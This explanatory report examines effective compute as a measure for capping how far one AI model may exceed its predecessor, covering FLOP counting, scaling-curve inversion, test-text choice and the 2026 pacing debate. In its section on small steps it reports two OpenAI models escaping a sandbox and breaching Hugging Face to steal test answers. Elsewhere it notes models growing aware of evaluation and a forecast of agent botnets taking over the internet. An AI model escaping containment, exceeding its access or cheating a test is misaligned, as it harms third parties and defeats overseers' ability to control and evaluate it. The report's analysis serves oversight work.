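# Effective compute as a measure for capping the step from one AI model to the next

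## What effective compute is and why it might be capped

Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation an AI developer would have needed to train a given model with the methods of some earlier date. It combines the two main sources of progress, more hardware and better methods, into one number, so that models trained years apart can be compared. AI companies have used it in their safety policies since 2023. Slowing AI development is under discussion in 2026, and effective compute could also be used for that, through a rule that no new model may exceed its predecessor's effective compute by more than a set multiple.

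### Training compute and loss

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little. The adjustments take arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model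 poses systemic risk, would therefore take about a thousand such chips a year, even if they always ran at their rated speed.

The first stage of training is pretraining, and its task is simple to state. The model reads a huge body of text in small pieces, or tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is the average error in these predictions on text the model has not seen:

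$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$. Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is $e^L$, which is 2 and 4 in these two cases, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model's prediction is spread over. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on this one task as the key to understanding advances in AI generally.

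When a developer raises training compute and divides the increase sensibly between more parameters and more text, loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve, a pattern called a scaling law. The curve flattens because part of the loss reflects real unpredictability in language, which no amount of compute would eliminate, and each tenfold increase in FLOP removes only a roughly constant fraction of the rest, called the reducible loss.

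Capability, meaning what the model can do, follows loss less closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though for many purposes an answer is either right or wrong.

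Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, chiefly reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, follows. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the model learns at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things, and that the pretraining loss reflects none of this. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but they cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A measure that only counts FLOP could therefore understate what post-training adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's loss figures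 that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

### From raw FLOP to effective compute

A rule about FLOP alone would be simpler, and legislators have already written some. The EU has a threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting duty at $10^{26}$ until President Trump revoked it. These thresholds trigger paperwork and testing. A cap on raw FLOP would not reliably limit how much stronger one model is than the last, because developers keep finding better architectures, training algorithms and ways to use data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an estimate that improved algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer that froze its FLOP would still have the equivalent of 2.5 times as much compute after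 one year and more than six times as much after two. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that much of the recent acceleration in AI research and development appears to come from gains in efficiency, not from compute as such.

Effective compute corrects for this. Heim and Koessler describe it as the compute that would have matched a model's performance if algorithms had stood still. In symbols,

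$$E = m \times C$$

where $C$ is the raw compute, the FLOP actually spent, and $m$ is the efficiency multiplier. The multiplier is the number of times more FLOP an older, fixed recipe would have needed to perform as well. ("Recipe" here covers every training choice other than scale: architecture, optimiser, data mix and schedule.) Researchers can estimate it by fitting the older recipe's scaling curve and finding the point where that curve reaches the new model's loss. So $m$ is always relative. An effective compute of $10^{27}$ FLOP means nothing definite until somebody adds which recipe served as the reference and which measure of performance the two had to match on.

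A cap on the step from one model to the next then takes the form

$$E_{\text{new}} \le k \times E_{\text{old}}$$

where $k$ is the largest step the rule permits. Suppose a developer trained its last model on $10^{26}$ FLOP. If that model's own recipe serves as the reference, its multiplier is 1 and its effective compute is also $10^{26}$. For the next model the developer plans 3 times the FLOP, and its researchers have meanwhile made the recipe 3.3 times as efficient. Effective compute rises by $3 \times 3.3 = 9.9$, a step of about 10, or one order of magnitude. Anyone counting only FLOP would see a step of 3. A cap of 10 would just let the new model through. A cap of 5 would not, and the developer would have to cut the run to about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, assuming the better recipe keeps its advantage at that smaller size. Better methods use up the allowance just as more chips do.

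### The case for small steps

Developers find many of their models' faults after training, when testing, monitoring and ordinary use turn up problems that nobody predicted. They correct these problems and carry the corrections into the next model. If that model is only modestly stronger, most of what the developer has learned should still apply, and a fault that slips through will probably do limited damage before someone notices. If effective compute jumps a hundredfold, the developer would be applying safeguards that worked on the weaker model to a much stronger one without any trial in between, and the first serious fault might do damage that nobody can undo.

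An incident from July 2026 roughly illustrates this. Two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own and that OpenAI then deactivated the research system. The fault was serious, but people recovered from it. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he wants companies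 to take enough time to align and safeguard each model and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, but does not want development to stop. If his forecast is even roughly right, it was valuable to encounter the fault first in the weaker system.

All this assumes that capability does not leap within a single permitted step, and GPT-3's arithmetic is weak evidence that it sometimes does. It also assumes that faults can be detected. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. Replacing one large step with five small ones does not help if a fault stays hidden throughout. A limit on the size of steps also does not restrict how often a developer can take them, so a developer could take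 several in quick succession unless the rule also set a minimum interval or a yearly total.

A cap might also lead to a large jump later, which is what it is meant to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises this problem for a limit on loss, and it applies to effective compute too. Researchers at a capped company would keep discovering better algorithms that the company could not fully use. If the cap lapsed, or the company chose to break it, the next model could use the whole backlog at once. If the algorithms leaked, a rival could use them. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because they argue that the backlog does net harm only if the later burst does more harm than the extra time did good. That seems right, but it makes the case for a cap depend on how the cap is eventually lifted.

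### From company policies to the pacing debate

Effective compute was first used in AI governance in companies' own policies. Heim and Koessler cite policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind published in 2024, and describe the use of effective compute to decide when to test a model during training. Using it to schedule tests is much less restrictive than capping it.

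The idea of a ceiling gained ground in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, and were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to the letter's text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, society may need to "buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Everyone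 may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat, as Axios explained in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A shared rule needs a shared measure, so building the tools the signatories requested is partly a technical problem.

Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had drafted options for such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. The options included a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for openly published safety work, and a ceiling on assessed risk. One option would bar companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. The paper suggested checking progress under the compute shares with a capability measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from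 many benchmarks.

In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed "common limits" based partly on them. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The matter had some urgency because OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Effective compute can also be calculated from loss, by converting it into the FLOP an older training recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. A regulator can then state a cap as a multiple of the previous model's effective compute.

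That multiple may not be accurate enough to enforce. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to tie it to or when in a model's life to measure it, and outside bodies had neither the access nor the expertise to check a company's figure. Heim and Koessler were less concerned about the exact method of counting raw FLOP, because training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two shifts the date at which the largest models cross a fixed threshold by only six months. The same error matters much more under a cap on steps, because the cap applies to the ratio between two models, and the permitted ratio may itself be small. If the developer with 3 times the FLOP and a recipe 3.3 times as efficient could be wrong about the efficiency multiplier by a factor of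 1.5 in either direction, the true step could be anywhere between 6.6 and 14.9, and a regulator with a cap of 10 could not tell whether the developer had kept to it.

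## Counting the raw training compute

Capping the step from one model to the next requires knowing $C$, the FLOP used to train each of the two models, before adjusting for better methods. Developers calculate $C$ either from the size of the model and the amount of training text or from the chips used and the hours they ran.

### Two methods of counting

The first method starts from the work that each token requires. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change every parameter so that the prediction would have been better, and costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

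$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, and a detailed calculation gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$. The gap is only about 6% because Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Training mainly on texts of over 100,000 tokens would require the detailed calculation.

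Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some blocks of parameters, and $P$ should include only these active parameters. If an eighth of the parameters are active for each token, using the total in the formula overstates the compute eightfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

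$$C = n \times t \times H \times U$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time they ran in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of one chip and $U$ the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation in language model training usually lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier results. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose they ran for 75 days at 40% utilisation. The product is $4.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a tenth more than the first method gave. But somebody who knew the chips and the dates and had to guess the utilisation could defend anything from $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $6.3 \times 10^{25}$.

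Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4 for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The difference can be larger for individual models. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculates the compute of eight unnamed small models. One has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, from which the Commission calculates $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 50% utilisation. To reach that figure by the first method, the model would have had to train on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list whose token count the Commission gives. Probably either the utilisation was far below 50% or the chips were also doing something else.

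Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens processed per second, divided by the most that the hardware could process in theory. Calculating that maximum requires the number of FLOP per token, which is $6P$, so a developer who puts this utilisation into the second formula is just calculating $6PD$ again. Comparing the two counts is a useful check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as readings from the chips.

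### What belongs in the count

Both formulas require first deciding which computation belongs to the model. This hardly mattered when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers now use much more of their compute outside pretraining. For its $10^{25}$ threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

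Reinforcement learning is the largest addition. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and training shifts the model towards the better ones. Producing the attempts takes only forward passes, but there may be a great many. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP to search for each move and $10^{11}$ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would capture less than 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because its results depended on the program's state at that moment and had little value for training any other program. The Commission's annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, though its general rule seems to cover the attempts as well as the updates. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement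 learning, was growing tenfold every three to five months, and that a FLOP used there added more capability than one used in pretraining.

Erben and colleagues and the Commission disagree on when to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort behind human writing. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. It also counts discarded data, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. GPT-4o wrote that data, and a developer that buys text from another company's model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model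 has, so it can only guess at the FLOP.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to imitate the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, assigns to each token. Meta used it to make the smaller Llama 4 models. Suppose the student has 50 billion active parameters and the teacher a trillion, and both train on the same 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, running the teacher over the text to get its probabilities takes $4 \times 10^{25}$, and training the teacher took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. The student's total is $6 \times 10^{24}$ if only its own training counts, $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ if running the teacher also counts, and $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, or 28 times the lowest figure, if the teacher's training counts too. The Commission expressly leaves out the teacher's training but does not say whether to include running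 the teacher, which in this example decides whether the student crosses $10^{25}$ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would include it. Under a cap on steps, leaving out the teacher's training is defensible only if the cap also applies to the teacher, even if the developer never releases it.

The Commission also exempts the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that building one may involve generating millions of responses, and that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

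Failed experiments and abandoned runs do not count either, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies spend a lot of compute finding out which recipes work best. This omission does little harm to effective compute, because if an experiment leads to a better recipe, the gain appears in the next model's efficiency multiplier. The Commission's wording may cause trouble, though, because it exempts research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and AI systems now do some of that research.

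When a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an older base, it is unclear how much of the compute belongs to the new model. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The Commission includes the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses. So if a base took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and its successor adds $10^{25}$, the successor's total is $4 \times 10^{25}$ and the raw step is 1.33. Counting only the new training would give a step of 0.33.

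Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, in the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A cap could not safely use this test for successive versions of one model, because a developer could add 30% each time without ever triggering it. After nine such updates, total training compute would have grown more than tenfold.

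Combining finished models causes a similar dispute. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, joined into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest, because joining models adds much less capability than one would expect from their total compute, though they concede that a developer could hide FLOP this way. The Commission would count all ten, for a total of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

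The last choice is whether to count operations differently depending on their numerical precision. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this on the grounds that models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats differ little in performance. The hardware formula still depends on the format, so using the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit training run, or the reverse, makes the result wrong by about a factor of two.

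### Developers' logs and outsiders' estimates

A developer has the chip records, the architecture and the token counts, so it can apply both methods. But the Commission asks only for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, with the assumptions written down. Under a cap on steps, if the estimates for the two models were off by 30% in opposite directions, a reported raw step of 3 could really be as low as 1.6 or as high as 5.6. Much of the error should cancel if the developer counts both models in the same way, so a cap would have to specify the method as well as the limit.

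Outsiders have to guess at several of the inputs. Even then, the two methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, according to a 2022 finding by Epoch AI researchers that Erben and colleagues report. But an estimate can be further from the truth than that if the guesses behind both methods are wrong together. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind, gave an example in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters, 120 training tokens per active parameter, and 8-bit numbers. After a disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026, Nesov's guess fell to about 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens each, in 16-bit. By the first formula that is $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. The hardware estimate falls by the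 same factor, because it now assumes half as many chips, each performing half as many operations per second. The two methods agreed both before and after the revision, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

Anthropic had previously corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor, after he published a piece on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to a note that Willison reproduced, the company told Mollick that the model would not be considered a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

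### Frontier models below $10^{26}$ FLOP

Nesov changed his estimate after a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for the safety of its scaling. In a post on X on 4 December 2026, McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is an upper limit for most of the models, and Nesov thinks it is compatible with a higher total for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. Its significance also depends on whether it counts the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data, since a distilled model could stay below $10^{26}$ FLOP only because its teacher's training is left out.

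According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ on its own will miss some strong models, because much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended $10^{25}$. The company expects the lower threshold to catch more of its own models than most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently. It cannot check this, since the other developers keep their figures secret too.

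Raw compute can fall from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less for GPT-5 when it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Nesov's comment gives a similar example for pretraining, though the numbers are guesses. If Claude Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and methods that Anthropic found afterwards cut the compute needed by a factor of three, the company could now train an equally strong model with $10^{26}$ FLOP. The step would be one third in raw compute but 1 in effective compute.

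## Reading effective compute off a reference scaling curve

Nobody can observe effective compute directly. A developer could train increasingly large models with the old recipe until one matched the new model, but the last run would cost several times as much as the new model did. Developers can instead extrapolate from a series of smaller runs with that recipe.

### The procedure

1. Choose a test text that none of the models has trained on, and use the same text throughout.
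2. Train a ladder of models of rising size with the reference recipe, and record the FLOP and the loss of each.
3. Fit the reference curve $L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$ to these points.
4. Measure the new model's loss, $L_{\text{new}}$, on the same text.
5. Invert the curve to find the raw compute at which the reference recipe would have reached that loss:

$$E = \left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

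6. Divide $E$ by the compute $C$ that the new model actually used. The result is the efficiency multiplier $m$.

In the fitted curve, $L_\infty$ is the floor, $A$ sets the height of the curve above it, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks.

The shape of the curve follows from a more detailed law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues in which loss depends separately on the number of parameters $P$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

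$$L = L_\infty + \frac{a}{P^{\beta}} + \frac{b}{D^{\gamma}}$$

The term with $P$ is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with $D$ is the error from having too little text. Training takes about $6PD$ FLOP, so on a fixed budget more parameters mean less text. If the developer always picks the split with the lowest loss, both terms shrink in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = \beta\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.30, $\alpha$ is 0.15. Every run in the ladder has to follow the same rule for the split, because a few suboptimal runs among optimal ones would bend the curve. For example, a developer might train a small model on more text than is optimal because small models are cheaper to run, but this gives a higher loss for the same FLOP.

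Loss is convenient for matching models because it falls smoothly with compute, so a developer can invert the curve to find the compute that corresponds to a given loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, 2022) found that perplexity, the exponential of loss, predicted models' behavior better than their size or training compute did. Researchers can also match models on benchmark scores, which reflect post-training but can give a different multiplier.

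### A worked example

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this a very natural way for an AI company to do the calculation, and illustrates it with made-up compute figures. Take those figures and add some equally made-up losses. A developer trained its old model with $10^{25}$ FLOP and its new one with $3 \times 10^{25}$. The ladder for the old recipe gives a floor of 1.70 and an $\alpha$ of 0.15:

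| Raw compute with the old recipe (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 2.546 | 0.846 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.299 | 0.599 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.124 | 0.424 |
| $10^{25}$ (the old model) | 2.000 | 0.300 |
| $10^{26}$ (extrapolated) | 1.912 | 0.212 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to about 71% of its previous value. The new model has a loss of 1.912 on the same text. The old recipe would have needed about $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach that loss, so the new model's effective compute is about $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 3.3 times the $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP it actually used, and about 10 times the old model's $10^{25}$ FLOP. With the old recipe, $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have brought the loss down to 1.954, so the extra compute and the better recipe contributed about equally to the improvement.

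The step can also be written without any FLOP in it:

$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{new}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

$A$ has dropped out, and so has the new model's raw compute, which the developer needs only to divide the step between hardware and methods. This makes the counting problems less serious. A step calculated from loss is the same whether or not a distilled model's total includes its teacher's compute. It also doesn't change if the developer overstates the FLOP of every run in the ladder by 30%. The result does depend on accurate values for the losses, the floor and the exponent. Small errors in any of them grow because the formula raises the ratio of reducible losses to the power of 6.7.

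A developer can't measure a model's loss before training it. To find out whether a planned run would exceed the cap, the developer has to train a second ladder of smaller models with the new recipe and use it to forecast the loss at the planned FLOP.

Davidson also describes a variant that holds compute fixed. The developer trains the new recipe with only the old model's $10^{25}$ FLOP and finds the point on the old curve that matches this smaller model. If that point is $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, the multiplier is 2.5, and multiplying by the threefold increase in compute gives a step of 7.5 instead of 10. Davidson wants this figure to forecast how fast AI would improve if algorithms got better but compute did not grow. For a cap, the full-size measurement is better because some methods help more at larger scale and people will use the full-size model.

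### Anthropic's definition and its disappearance

Anthropic (2023) included a version of this procedure in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out how it would manage catastrophic risks. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic would track it through the model's capabilities, for example by "cross-entropy loss on a test set". The company committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even during a training run. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where a test would trigger a warning and the point where it expected real danger. In the worked example, a fourfold jump from the old model corresponds to a loss of 1.944, and a sixfold jump to 1.929.

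The definition left out most of what someone would need to repeat the calculation. It didn't specify a test set or a date after which improvements stopped counting. It also covered fine-tuning techniques, whose benefits hardly show up in test-set loss. Anthropic dealt with this by adding a round of tests every three months, regardless of effective compute.

None of this mattered much for scheduling tests, where a rough figure is good enough, but the company later moved away from effective compute. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy completely. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the term "effective compute" only in its changelog. The company now reports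 on risk every three to six months, and also when it judges a model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A footnote still uses a related idea to explain what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, a 9-fold "effective scaleup", then a year at double speed would bring about 81-fold. The footnote gives no method for measuring either factor, so a regulator that wanted to cap steps would have to write its own specification for measuring effective compute.

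### Choosing the test text

A reference curve is valid only for the text it was measured on, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula on three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. In the version they selected, the exponents are the same for every test set, but the coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ. Changing the text therefore means measuring every model on the curve again.

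OpenAI measured the losses it published in November on code held out of training (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). One advantage of code is that a company can take it from its own repositories, which have never been on the internet. Another is that writing code is a large part of what AI systems now do in AI research. But a developer can easily change its loss on code by changing the training mix. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". Adding more code would probably lower a model's loss on code by more than its loss on ordinary prose, and an efficiency multiplier measured on code would then exaggerate the general gain.

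Anyone can repeat a measurement made on public web text. *Parameter Golf* describes a competition to build small language models in which the entrants train on FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web pages, and the organisers score the models on a held-out slice of it. This works because every entrant uses the same training data. A commercial developer that collects text from the whole web may well have picked up the test slice too, and a model predicts memorised text almost perfectly. If the new model in the worked example had memorised just 1% of the test text, its loss would drop from 1.912 to about 1.893 and the step would be 19 instead of 10. Under a cap, this contamination would count against the developer, whereas contamination in the old model would help the developer by making the step look smaller.

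Private text avoids the problem as long as it stays private, though outsiders then have to trust whoever holds it. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for evaluating all the leading companies. Collecting the text does seem fairly easy, but keeping it usable for years is probably harder. The third party would have to replace any text that leaked and then measure the reference curve on the replacement, so developers would need to keep the weights of every model in the ladder.

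The held-out text also has to be long enough and varied enough. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers usually report a single perplexity for held-out text that spans many domains, each with its own distribution of language. Their benchmark does not assume that a model that fits one domain well will also fit the others.

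There is some evidence that the choice of text doesn't matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied how fast benchmark scores rise among open-weight models whose base versions have the same perplexity. The result depended little on whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data. But Ivanov was estimating a trend across many models, where oddities of individual training mixes tend to average out. A cap compares two models from one developer, and a change in the training mix between them could shift the result. It would be safer to calculate the step separately on several kinds of text, and to set in advance whether the average or the highest figure counts.

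### Counting bytes instead of tokens

Loss is averaged per token, and developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces shorter tokens gives the model more predictions to make, each easier on average, so the loss per token falls even if the model understands the text no better. Davidmanheim raised this problem as soon as OpenAI proposed common limits. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

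They are right, and the adjustment comes from the link between prediction and compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes at least $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, for anyone who has the same model to decode it. Adding this up over a text gives the smallest file into which the model could compress it, and practical methods come within a couple of bits of that size for long texts. The size of the file in bits is a property of the whole text, so it can be divided by something that no tokenizer affects, such as the number of bytes in the original:

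$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i = \frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes, $N$ the number of tokens and $L$ the loss per token. Suppose the test text is 4 million bytes long and the old tokenizer splits it into a million tokens. The old model's loss of 2.00 per token is then 0.72 bits per byte. Suppose the developer switches to a tokenizer that produces 5% more tokens, and trains a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before. Its loss per token is $2.00/1.05 = 1.905$. On the old curve, that looks like a step of nearly 13, although nothing has improved. With 25% more tokens the loss would be 1.60, which is below the curve's floor, so no step could be read off it. In bits per byte both models score 0.72, so the step is 1, as it should be. If the tokenizer stays the same, converting to bits per byte only rescales the curve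 and leaves every step unchanged.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an equivalent correction that multiplies one model's loss by the ratio of the two models' token counts. It tests the formula on an imaginary model that predicts text as well as Meta's Llama 70B but uses twice as many tokens, and the formula gives the two models equal scores. The correction assumes that a tokenizer only spreads the same total difficulty over more or fewer tokens, but the post acknowledges that some ways of cutting text may make the whole task systematically easier or harder. This matters little for a cap, because a tokenizer that lets a model predict the same bytes with fewer bits is an improvement in the recipe, and effective compute ought to include it.

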